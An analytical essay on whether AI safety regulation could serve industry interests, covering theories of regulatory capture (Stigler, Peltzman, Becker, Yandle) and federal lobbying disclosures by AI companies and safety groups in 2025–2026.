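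3. Companies will lobby alone on matters peculiar to them, such as export licences for their own chips, and through shared associations on matters that affect them all, such as liability.

4. Industry will do better on definitions, thresholds, exemptions and enforcement budgets than on publicised votes. Culpepper's account would be in trouble if companies won just as often after an issue had become salient, or if the quiet stages of a bill regularly made it stricter.

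5. Money will be least able to predict the outcome where it is on both sides. Chip exports and preemption should therefore produce more reversals than proposals that set a united industry against the public.

6. When a diffuse interest does win, the record will usually contain a patron or political entrepreneur, and often an ally with a concentrated stake of its own, such as state officials who want to keep their powers. A string of strict AI laws with no such people behind them would suggest that public opinion needs less help than the theory supposes.

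7. Developers will support some duties that bind all their rivals while declining to adopt the same duties alone. Support that vanishes once a bill would cover the company itself, or that extends only to burdens its competitors would feel more, would point away from Mill's reasoning and towards plain commercial advantage.

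## How safety rules could serve companies: theories of regulatory capture

A company that asks for regulation may expect to profit from it. Economists worked out how in the 1970s and 1980s, mainly by studying airlines, trucking, oil and pollution control. Critics of AI safety laws now borrow their arguments. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers rules or their enforcement away from the public interest and towards its own. The resulting rules may be strict enough to shut out competitors or too weak to restrain anyone.

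### Stigler's market for regulation

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Governments can compel people to do things, which no company can, and Stigler listed four favours that an industry might want from that power: cash, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) and fixed prices.

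American oil refiners had obtained import quotas rather than cash, which seems the simplest form of government help. The quotas cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, though by Stigler's estimate the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. Stigler argued that refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer. He therefore predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk lines since 1938.

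Industries get such favours by giving political parties the votes and resources they need. Stigler drew on Olson to explain why producers organise better than consumers (ProMarket, 2021).

One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing freight to them. Trucks competed better on short journeys than on long ones, so railroads with longer average hauls had less reason to fight them. States with longer rail hauls did allow heavier trucks, as did states with more farm trucks and better roads. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks serving two or more railroad stations to 7,000 pounds, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one station and so did not compete with the train. Another test, on the dates when states began to license occupations, gave weaker results. Stigler acknowledged that more than half of his estimates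 were not statistically significant.

The closest AI equivalent of an airline certificate would be a government licence to train large models. Established developers would find it easier to get one, and each refusal to a new developer would protect them from competition. Stigler's airline example applies poorly to a law that only makes developers publish their safety tests, because nobody can use such a law to refuse entry. The law can still favour large companies, but only because they can more easily afford the cost of complying.

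Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Stigler’s Economic Theory of Regulation* objects that his phrase "as a rule" was stronger than he could support. Stigler did allow for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, and thought the same theory could explain them.

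### Why an industry rarely gets everything

Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, asked in 1976 how far a politician would go to please an industry. Suppose the politician sets the price p of the industry's product. Political support, M, rises with the industry's profit, π, and falls as customers pay more. Support is greatest when

(∂M/∂π) × (dπ/dp) = −∂M/∂p

The left side is the support the politician gains from the industry when the price rises slightly, and the right side is the support the politician loses among customers. At the price a cartel would choose, profit is at its peak, so dπ/dp is zero and so is the left side. A small price cut from there would cost the industry almost nothing and please every customer. The politician therefore sets a price below the cartel's, and the industry gets only part of what it wants.

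Peltzman's model makes capture a matter of degree. Under it, a legislator who wants support from both a large AI developer and many start-ups would set a lower barrier to entry than the large developer would like. Peltzman also accepted that a rule can do good overall and still reduce competition. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives his examples: established drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close or sell.

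In 1983 Gary Becker added competition between pressure groups. He reasoned that a favour to one group usually costs the others more than the group gains, and that this waste grows faster than the favour. For example, a hypothetical rule might be worth $100 million to large developers and cost everyone else $110 million. Doubling the favour to $200 million might raise the cost to $260 million. The losers would have more reason to fight the second $100 million than the first, because it would cost them $150 million. On this account, the most wasteful favours meet the strongest resistance, and policies that leave society richer have an advantage.

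Becker's argument requires the losers to organise, which Olson thought a large public would fail to do. Becker also did not think that competition always prevented capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) quote his later description of the regulation of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant mortgage companies, as an "economically disastrous example" of capture.

### Bootleggers, Baptists and Andreessen

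Bruce Yandle joined a US government economic council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, and was surprised to find companies that feared he would succeed in removing costly rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) he compared these companies to bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally. Baptists want the law to close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they object to drinking, and bootleggers want the same law because it closes their competitors. "Bootleggers and Baptists" became the name for any coalition in which one party wants a rule on moral grounds and another profits from it.

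Yandle wrote in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that neither bootleggers nor Baptists can usually succeed alone, since politicians need both a respectable reason and material support. He also told readers to look at the details of a rule, because a bootlegger supports a ban on Sunday sales but not a ban on Sunday drinking. His warning signs included rules that dictate a technology and rules that treat newcomers more strictly than existing firms. In 1977, for example, Congress required costly scrubbers on all new coal-fired power plants, even those that burned clean coal. The requirement helped eastern producers of dirty coal by removing much of the advantage of cleaner western coal.

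The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" idea to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He told a podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). In his version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if regulation protected a few approved companies from start-ups and open-source rivals. "The problem with the Bootleggers is that they win," he wrote (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2023). The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, also casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists.

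Andreessen (2023) suggested that anyone who receives a salary or grant to spread alarm about AI is probably a bootlegger too. This changes Yandle's theory, because his bootlegger profits when the law restricts competitors, while a salaried advocate gets paid whether or not the law passes and might raise more money after a defeat. Pay can bias a person's judgement, but Andreessen's test would also disqualify the paid staff on his own side.

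The Baptist may be right even where a bootlegger exists. One of Yandle's examples is the limit on logging that protected the northern spotted owl and raised timber companies' profits. Those profits had no bearing on whether the owl needed protection. Likewise, a developer's profit from a testing law has no bearing on whether an untested model could help someone build a weapon. But it does give legislators a reason to check whether each clause reduces the danger or only reduces competition.

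The theory also does not show that the profiteer made any difference, since the Baptists might have won alone. It fits the campaign against regulation too. Some people oppose AI rules because they believe in free enterprise or open science, and they have allies whose companies would save money. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups and gains if they face fewer rules. That is a reason to check his argument, but it does not refute it, just as a donor's financial interest would not refute a safety advocate's argument.

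### Raising rivals' costs

A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. In Yandle's owl example, the timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres to comply with rules protecting the bird. Those protections also closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers, and lumber prices rose sharply. Weyerhaeuser's profit for one quarter of 1992 was 81% higher than a year earlier.

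Fixed costs can have a similar effect. If a hypothetical safety law cost every AI developer $5 million a year for tests, paperwork and lawyers, that would be 0.01% of revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion and 1% for one that takes in $500 million. An exemption for small developers would reverse the difference, because only the larger ones would pay.

| Hypothetical rule | Developer with $50 billion in revenue | Developer with $500 million in revenue |
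|---|---|---|
| $5 million a year for everyone | 0.01% | 1% |
| $5 million a year, but only above $1 billion in revenue | 0.01% | Nothing |
| A fee of 0.1% of revenue | 0.1%, or $50 million | 0.1%, or $500,000 |

Despite the unequal burden in the top row, the law leaves the large developer $5 million worse off unless it wins new business. Suppose the small developer raises its prices to cover the cost, and $20 million in sales moves to the large one. If the large developer keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it earns $6 million and comes out $1 million ahead. If only $10 million in sales moves, it earns $3 million and ends up $2 million behind. Anyone who accuses a company of raising rivals' costs therefore needs some evidence about how much business would move, as well as a comparison of percentages.

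Under the $1 billion threshold, customers who switch because of the cost will tend to move to the smaller company. A large developer that supports this version can't be trying to burden a small start-up, but it might be trying to burden a rival of its own size. If it already runs the required tests, the law might cost it only $1 million more, while a large competitor with no testing team would have to spend $10 million.

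Thresholds also create problems. A company that grows past $1 billion in revenue owes $5 million, so it has a small reason to stay below the threshold or split itself up. Policy analyst Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a fixed threshold meant to cover today's most advanced models will eventually cover many more, including those of smaller firms that may be unable to comply. This risk is greatest when the threshold depends on a model's characteristics, such as the computing power used in training, because a company that crosses a revenue threshold at least has revenue to spend on compliance.

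Small firms can also defend themselves politically. Stigler found that the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest received 3.8%. He attributed this to small firms having more political influence than their market share would suggest. Exemptions for small AI companies may partly reflect the same influence. These exemptions can leave a dangerous model unregulated if a small company builds it.

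### The case against a central regulator

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf applied this literature to AI in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), an article in the journal *AI and Society* on the risk that companies will capture the rules meant to make AI safe. If that risk is serious, supporters of a regulator have to show that AI is dangerous and also compare an unregulated industry with the agency that would probably exist after years of lobbying, which may be quite different from the one they designed.

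Ball, whom 80,000 Hours describes as the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, also worries about pressure from outside the AI industry. He made his argument during the debate over California's SB 1047, in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The essay draws on public choice, a branch of economics that assumes officials respond to incentives, such as budgets and careers, much as people in business do.

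In the essay, Ball assumes that within 10 to 20 years AI will threaten the income of well-connected professionals such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that regulators will feel pressure from them. Ball then imagines an agency with a narrow duty to prevent catastrophes caused by frontier models. If catastrophes are rare, its staff have little to do, and if one occurs, the FBI and state prosecutors will probably take charge. Meanwhile, parents begin to teach their children at home with AI, public schools lose pupils, and teachers' unions demand action. The agency has no authority over education, but it regulates the models the parents use.

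Legislators might ask the agency whether those models are biased or follow the state curriculum. Its staff could reopen the developers' safety paperwork, find its assurances inadequate, and issue a subpoena. A grateful legislature might then give the agency more money and wider powers. All of this could happen without corruption, and AI companies would be among those harmed. Ball concludes that a regulator of models, rather than of their uses, can become a weapon for anyone who benefits from the status quo.

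Each step of the argument is plausible, but all of them have to occur together, and the essay gives no example of an agency where they did. Courts could stop an agency that used its safety powers to protect teachers' jobs. A reader replied under the essay that having no agency might be worse, because after a scandal politicians would regulate AI anyway, in a panic and under pressure from the same groups. Ball's reasoning also applies to existing professional boards, which could restrict AI in medicine or law without any new AI regulator.

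According to *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*, Ball opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025, after new "reasoning" models had impressed him. He proposes that the government authorise competing private bodies to certify developers. Developers who chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over harm done by people who misuse their models.

Ball's plan deserves the same suspicion as a government agency, because protection from lawsuits is valuable to developers and a certifier competing for their business has a reason to be lenient. The plan includes safeguards against certifiers competing to be the most lenient, and the government would oversee them. Ball wrote it while he was a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that favours a market in independent auditors. The plan's merits depend on how well the oversight works, regardless of his employer.

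### Safety work as a shield against regulation

Andreessen and Ball give less attention to the danger of too little regulation. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter write that business pressure to reduce regulation, which they call corrosive capture, is probably now much more common than efforts to build barriers to entry. Many newer health, safety and environmental rules apply to industry as a whole, and companies mostly want to spend less on complying with them. The AI policy experts whom Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* also mainly feared weak or absent rules.

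Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies use safety techniques to avoid laws or to change them, a distinction they adapt from the legal scholar Tim Wu. For example, a company might try to avoid privacy law by using synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real records. The company can argue that the law does not cover this data because it was created, not collected from anyone.

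Yew and Judge's main example of changing the law is evaluations, the tests developers use to check whether a model has dangerous abilities. Anthropic's safety policy describes evaluations as providing "strong evidence" about what a model can do. Yet in 2024 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told California that because the science was so young, legislators should avoid being too prescriptive too early. OpenAI had also called the science "nascent" in 2023 and asked the government to help it mature. Yew and Judge see a loop in these statements, in which companies treat the tests as good enough to justify self-regulation but too immature for binding law, so the remedy is always more research.

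The two positions are less contradictory than they look. A test can be useful to its designers and still be a poor choice to write into a statute, because a better one may appear within months. That is a fair objection to a law that names particular tests, but a much weaker one to a law that requires companies to publish the tests they have chosen and the results.

Yew and Judge acknowledge that the techniques may work as promised and say they are examining what else the techniques do for a company. Most of their evidence consists of company statements and policies, which show what arguments companies made but seldom whether anyone acted on them. They come closest to showing that someone did in the case of open-source software, which Google asked the European Union in 2021 to leave out of the AI Act. The final law contains an exemption, though not for high-risk systems. This sequence fits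 their argument but does not show that Google's request caused the exemption.

A badly designed safety requirement can also be worse than none. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, built a mathematical model of a company that develops a general AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. If the law sets minimum safety spending badly, the developer can free-ride on what the other company has to do, and overall safety falls. Better rules in the model make the product safer and leave both companies better off.

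### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss think people diagnose capture far too readily. They cite an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission would come to see things as the railroads did. Scholars have quoted him ever since, but the letter shows only what one interested observer expected. A leaked email from an AI company that hoped to benefit from a new agency would have the same limitation.

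Stigler had advised researchers to work out the purpose of a law from its effects. But every regulation benefits somebody, so researchers who look for a winner are almost certain to find one. In 1927, for instance, American radio regulators refused to expand the range of frequencies open to broadcasters. Later writers attributed the decision to the influence of established stations that wanted to keep out competitors. When Moss and a colleague examined the history, they found no evidence that the stations had improperly influenced the regulators, and every major group involved, including listeners, had supported the decision.

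Carpenter and Moss therefore ask anyone who alleges capture to give a definition of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong, show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to explain a good part of it. They admit that intent is hard to prove and that some real cases will not meet their standard. Their standard could easily miss what other scholars call cultural capture, in which officials come to share an industry's worldview and sincerely believe that they are serving the public.

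They also separate weak capture from strong. Let B be the benefit of a rule to the public, K its ordinary cost, and C the loss that capture adds. The public is better off with the rule than without it as long as

B − K − C > 0

Suppose a safety law brings $10 billion in benefits and costs $4 billion. If lobbying cuts the benefits by $3 billion, the public still gains $3 billion, and the capture is weak. If lobbying cuts them by $8 billion, the public is $2 billion worse off, and the capture is strong. Only strong capture justifies abolishing or replacing the law. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is widespread and strong capture is rare. If so, the usual remedy would be to repair the law.

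The following checklist divides their three requirements into smaller questions and adds one about severity.

1. **Public interest:** What should the rule achieve, and for whom? The answer has to be specific enough to be wrong. "Safe innovation" fails, because almost any bill could claim to provide it.
2. **Shift:** Which clause or enforcement decision moved away from that aim? An earlier draft or a comparable law can serve as the baseline.
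3. **Gain:** How does the change benefit the company, after subtracting what the rule costs it?
4. **Action:** What did the company do to get this particular change? Proposed wording, or a record of a meeting about the clause, is better evidence than total spending on lobbying.
5. **Intent:** Did the company knowingly push policy away from the public interest, or did it gain by accident?
6. **Cause:** Could voters, other lobbies, a lack of expertise or ordinary political deadlock explain the change as well?
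7. **Severity:** Is the rule that remains better for the public than no rule at all?

Carpenter and Moss allow "industry" to be replaced with any other interest, so the same questions apply to teachers' unions, safety groups and their donors.

A large developer that campaigned for the hypothetical law costing every developer $5 million a year may gain from it. But if the public interest requires every developer to test its models, the campaign has not shifted the law away from that interest, and the charge of capture fails. If an early draft exempted small companies whose models posed little risk, and the large developer's lobbyists got the exemption removed, critics would have a specific change to investigate, and they could ask who else wanted it.

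Corrosive capture is harder to prove when a bill simply dies, because there is no final text to compare with the draft.

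## What lobbying disclosures show

American companies have to report each quarter how much they spent on federal lobbying, which subjects they raised and which parts of government they contacted. These reports allow rough comparisons between companies and their critics, provided the totals count the same things. Companies don't have to publish what their lobbyists asked for, which critics need to know to prove that a company changed a particular clause in a bill.

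### What companies have to report

A company with its own lobbyists reports its quarterly lobbying spending as a total rounded to the nearest $10,000. In Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June, that total covered AI standards, chip exports, military purchasing, children's safety, health care, energy and jobs. The company listed more than a dozen bills without dividing the total among them. As Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out, listing a topic does not show whether a company supports or opposes it. In the third quarter, for example, Anthropic reported lobbying on President Trump's order renaming AI "superintelligence", but the report does not show whether it supported the change.

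The reports give more detail about the lobbyists. In its first-quarter filing, Anthropic (2026) named seven, three of them new. One had been the Biden White House's liaison to the Senate until January 2025, and another had been deputy chief of staff to a member of the House until January 2026.

Companies can choose between two definitions of lobbying. The Lobbying Disclosure Act covers contacts with Congress and a wide range of federal officials. The tax code's definition adds state legislation and appeals to the general public but covers fewer federal officials. OpenAI and Anthropic use the first definition and Nvidia uses the second, according to Infobae (2026). Nvidia's total may therefore include state lobbying that the other two leave out, and it may omit some meetings with mid-ranking officials who deal with chip exports. Outsiders cannot convert one kind of total into the other.

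State lobbying doesn't appear in the disclosures of companies that use the first definition. Munis (2026) reported in *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* that OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing Illinois bills in 2026 on the duties of frontier developers. Their federal totals include no spending on those bills. Small advocacy groups are also more likely than large companies to fall below the reporting thresholds and stay out of the database.

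### What the companies spent

The table gives each company's reported spending on all federal lobbying, in millions of dollars. Most of the amounts for the big technology companies come from four Axios quarterly reviews: *Tech lobbying watch* (2023), *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The 2025 totals for the five largest spenders come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). Entries marked "under" or "at least" are limits inferred from press reports about which companies spent the most or set records.

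| Company | Q3 2023 | Q3 2025 | All of 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.1 | 5.8 | 26.29 | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 |
| Amazon | 4.3 | 4.4 | 17.89 | 4.4 | under 6.0 | under 5.9 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 3.0 | 3.6 | 13.10 | 2.9 | 3.57 | under 5.9 |
| Microsoft | 2.3 | 2.0 | 9.36 | 2.6 | 2.69 | at least 2 |
| Nvidia | under 1 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| OpenAI | under 0.4 | under 1 | just under 3 | 1.02 | 1.2 | 1.53 |
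| Anthropic | at least 0.05 | 1.01 | 3.13 | 1.56 | 1.97 | 2.11 |

Meta's figure for the third quarter of 2026, the highest among the big technology companies, comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Alphabet's row covers only Google. Munis's figure of $4.13 million for the first quarter of 2026 also includes Alphabet's other subsidiaries.

The seven companies reported spending about $78 million on lobbying in 2025. Meta and Amazon accounted for 57% of that, and OpenAI and Anthropic for 8%. This agrees with the prediction that a few large companies would do most of the spending, but it is weak evidence that they were lobbying on AI. Meta also lobbied on children's safety, privacy and encryption, and it was already spending $5.1 million a quarter in 2023, when AI was a smaller part of its agenda.

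The growth of a company's lobbying spending is more revealing than its size. Meta's third-quarter spending rose by less than 2% between 2025 and 2026, while Anthropic's more than doubled. OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, according to PowerMap (2026). Anthropic's quarterly reports, which Legilist has collected, total only $720,000 for 2024.

Nvidia's lobbying spending rose from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.9 million in 2025. It tripled between the second and third quarters of 2025, while the company was lobbying on export controls. Anthropic's first-quarter spending more than quadrupled between 2025 and 2026, when it was in dispute with the Pentagon. Each company had a problem that its competitors did not share, and under Olson's theory a firm in that position is expected to pay for its own lobbying. The timing does not prove that these problems caused the increases, because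 both businesses were also growing rapidly.

### Why POGO's total is higher

In October 2026 the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter. News outlets repeated the number from POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The companies' own reports add up to less:

$2.15 million + $2.11 million + $1.53 million = $5.79 million

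The two definitions of lobbying cannot explain the gap, although Infobae attributes it to them. The choice of definition changes what a company reports, but it cannot change the sum of reports already filed.

POGO probably added the fees that outside lobbying firms reported receiving from the three companies to the companies' own totals, which should already include those fees, so the same money was counted twice. Legis1, a data service, openly does this for Anthropic, adding $1.02 million from outside firms to $3.92 million from the company's reports. The same practice may explain why Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026) gives Anthropic $1.18 million for the third quarter of 2025, when the company reported $1.01 million.

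POGO also found a 23% increase from the second quarter to the third, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. The three companies' second-quarter reports came to $4.42 million, using the $1.25 million that *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms* (2026) gives for Nvidia. The gap was therefore about $1.7 million in both quarters, which would fit with the companies paying outside firms at a steady rate.

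The $5.79 million figure is safer to use. If the double-counting explanation is correct, POGO overstated the level of spending but slightly understated its growth, since the companies' own totals rose by 31%. The difference is larger over a longer period. POGO puts the three companies' spending since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, while their own reports total about $28 million.

### Counting AI lobbyists and AI money

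Company totals cannot show how much lobbying is about AI, so researchers search the descriptions of what lobbyists discussed. In *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted 3,570 people who lobbied on AI at least once in 2025, or 26% of all 13,699 federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. They searched House records for mentions of artificial intelligence, data centres, autonomous vehicles and a few related terms, and nine in ten of the lobbyists they found had mentioned AI itself.

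A search like this counts a lobbyist who raised AI at one meeting the same as one who works on nothing else. Intuit, which sells tax software, ranks fourth on the list with 51 lobbyists, while Nvidia has 28. The method can also undercount. Someone who lobbied for data centres but wrote "energy infrastructure" on the form would not appear in the results. The consultants who represent a data-centre trade group in the committees of PJM, which runs the wholesale electricity market in parts of 13 states, would not appear either.

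Clients often share lobbyists, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted every pairing of a lobbyist with a client. The number of pairings rose from 1,672 in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025. Moore (2026), in *AI Boom on K Street*, mistakes these figures for numbers of individual lobbyists. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the pairings, and unions, universities and advocacy groups, including safety advocates, accounted for the other 18%. Officials who discuss AI with lobbyists are therefore mostly meeting people paid by business, but some of those people represent hospitals, film studios and electricity companies, whose interests often differ from those of AI developers.

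Bloomberg Government estimated that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025. Its analysts added up the client fees in every outside firm's report that contained one of their keywords. If a client paid $100,000 for work on AI, taxes and trade, they counted the full $100,000. Their keywords included "big data", "robotics" and "smart glasses" as well as AI, which would raise the total further.

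The estimate also leaves out what companies spend on their own lobbyists, which can be a large sum. Bloomberg Government found that Andreessen Horowitz paid outside lobbyists $1 million in 2025, but Axios put the firm's lobbying spending in the third quarter alone at $1.3 million. So although the $130 million overstates spending on outside firms' AI work, it may still be less than the total spent on AI lobbying.

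*K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reported a later Bloomberg Government figure of more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, yet the earlier analysis had described $37.2 million, in the fourth quarter, as a record. The analysts presumably changed their method or keywords, so comparing the two figures directly would exaggerate the growth.

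Issue One, a political reform group, adds up selected companies' total lobbying spending without separating out AI. Its 2025 total was $71 million for eight companies, according to Particle's *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. Issue One's *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes* (2025) includes Snap and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, among its eight companies, but not Amazon or Anthropic. For the first quarter of 2026, Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) gives a total of $20 million for 11 companies and their trade associations. Six of the companies, including Anthropic, together had 307 lobbyists.

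Issue One's daily averages for lobbying spending, $320,000 for the first half of 2025 and $226,000 for early 2026, are not directly comparable. The first divides spending by the days Congress was in session, and the second by all the days in the quarter. Dividing the 2025 spending by all the days in the period gives about $199,000 a day, which is less than the 2026 figure.

Some of the fastest growth in AI lobbying comes from companies that want to sell to the government. Dozens of AI-focused defence firms spent more than $10 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, up by over 60% in a year, according to OpenSecrets research reported in Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $9.4 million in the same period. Much of the defence firms' lobbying concerns military budgets,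 so a rise in total AI lobbying doesn't necessarily mean a greater effort to block regulation.

### What safety groups spent

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". His own group files lobbying reports, which he signs (Alliance for Secure AI Action, 2026), and POGO's total includes Anthropic, which wants some regulation. Safety groups do, however, have far less to spend.

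The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a research nonprofit, spent $310,000 through its own office in 2025 and paid an outside firm $110,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*. The site adds these to get $420,000, but its automated check marks the total as unverifiable. If the fund followed disclosure rules, the $310,000 already includes the $110,000 and is the amount to compare with the companies' reports. Anthropic spent ten times as much that year, and Nvidia almost 16 times as much.

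Americans for Responsible Innovation is a much bigger operation, with spending that Legis1 puts at $2.81 million. If that is a total over several years, like the $4.94 million Legis1 gives for Anthropic, the group has spent more than half as much as the company. If it covers a single year, the group spent nearly as much as Anthropic reported for 2025. Either way, the group doesn't fit well with the common picture of a few underpaid campaigners facing many lobbyists.

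Other cases are harder to classify. The Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which is linked to a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, filed two reports for the second quarter of 2026, each showing $110,000 for the same lobbying firm. According to Legis1 (2026), neither report gave an area of interest. Coefficient Giving funds many causes besides AI, so it would be wrong to count the whole sum as AI safety lobbying. The American Security Fund is easier to classify because a U.S. Senate record describes it as advocating for AI safety and biosecurity. A complete total would also include spending by groups such as Encode and the Future of Life Institute.

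Civil-rights groups also report modest amounts. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights spent $1.8 million in 2025 on all its issues, and the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund spent $50,000, according to Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*. Including this spending in the safety total would overstate it, just as including all of Meta's lobbying would overstate the AI total.

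A fairer comparison would count only the companies' lobbying on AI, which has to be estimated. If AI accounted for all of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Nvidia's lobbying spending and a tenth of Meta's, Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's, the seven companies spent about $18 million on it in 2025. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Americans for Responsible Innovation spent $3.1 million, assuming all of the latter's $2.81 million fell in that year. On these assumptions, the companies outspent the two groups by nearly six to one, compared with 25 to one when all the companies' lobbying is counted. The tenth is a guess and the comparison omits several safety groups, but it shows that the ratio depends heavily on which spending is counted.

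### How to count Anthropic

The six-to-one figure counts Anthropic with the other companies. Some supporters might object that Anthropic lobbies for safety rules, and Legis1 describes it as unusual among AI firms for backing state safety laws. But its first-quarter report for 2026 gives a single total of $1.56 million for lobbying on AI standards, export controls, military purchasing, energy projects and permits, so outsiders can't tell how much it spent on safety. The safety lobbying may also have served its business, since export controls hold back its Chinese competitors.

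The most defensible choice is to count all of Anthropic's spending as industry lobbying and to report how the figures would change if it were counted as safety advocacy. That change would cut the companies' advantage from nearly six to one to a little over two to one, and lower the combined third-quarter total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia from $5.79 million to $3.68 million. Counting it as industry lobbying is consistent with how most people would classify Microsoft's and Amazon's spending. Both companies supported tighter rules on chip exports in 2025, but few people would describe their lobbying budgets as safety advocacy.

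Readers cannot judge from this way of counting whether Anthropic's proposals are good or sincere. They would need to know the company's positions on particular bills, which the spending reports do not contain.

### Why companies spend so little

Given what the government can do to AI companies, their lobbying budgets are surprisingly small. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to its November securities filing. Its lobbying cost

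$2.11 million ÷ $17 billion ≈ 0.012% of revenue,

or about 12 cents for every $1,000. The company took in that much in roughly 16 minutes. A year earlier, it had spent $1.01 million on lobbying against revenue of $1.4 billion, or 0.07%. Its lobbying doubled while its revenue grew twelvefold.

In 1972, the economist Gordon Tullock noticed a puzzle about political spending. If it could buy valuable favours, companies should keep spending until another dollar brought back only a dollar in favours. Yet they spent tiny sums compared with what the government controlled. This is still true. Federal lobbying totalled $4.4 billion in 2024, according to Scholtens's *Federal lobbying set new record in 2024*, while the federal government spent more than $6 trillion.

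In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder concluded that most campaign money comes from individuals who give because they enjoy taking part in politics, much as they might give to a charity. On this view, the total is small because most donors aren't trying to buy anything. The explanation fits a $50 donation to a candidate better than it fits lobbying, because companies usually hire lobbyists to influence policy.

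Diminishing returns probably explain more. Suppose a new rule would cost Anthropic 1% of a quarter's revenue, or $170 million, and treat all of that as lost profit, which overstates the harm. A $2.11 million lobbying budget would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of the rule being adopted by about 1.2 percentage points, which it may well do. But a second $2.11 million would pay for more meetings with many of the same officials, who have limited time and have already heard the company's case. The decision to spend more depends on what the next dollar would achieve, which can't be worked out from an average such as the ratio of lobbying spending to revenue.

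Companies may also get some of what they want without paying for it, because the Trump administration has its own reasons to help AI developers. Some may spend less because they benefit from other companies' lobbying. Lobbying reports also leave out other ways of buying influence, such as the $20 million that Anthropic pledged to Public First Action, which is more than nine times its lobbying spending for the quarter. Low lobbying spending is therefore consistent with either strong or weak influence.

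### Does lobbying change the outcome?

The most thorough study of this question is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues. They randomly selected 98 issues on which people were lobbying in Washington, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed each issue for four years. Sampling issues kept them from studying only famous victories, as researchers are often tempted to do.

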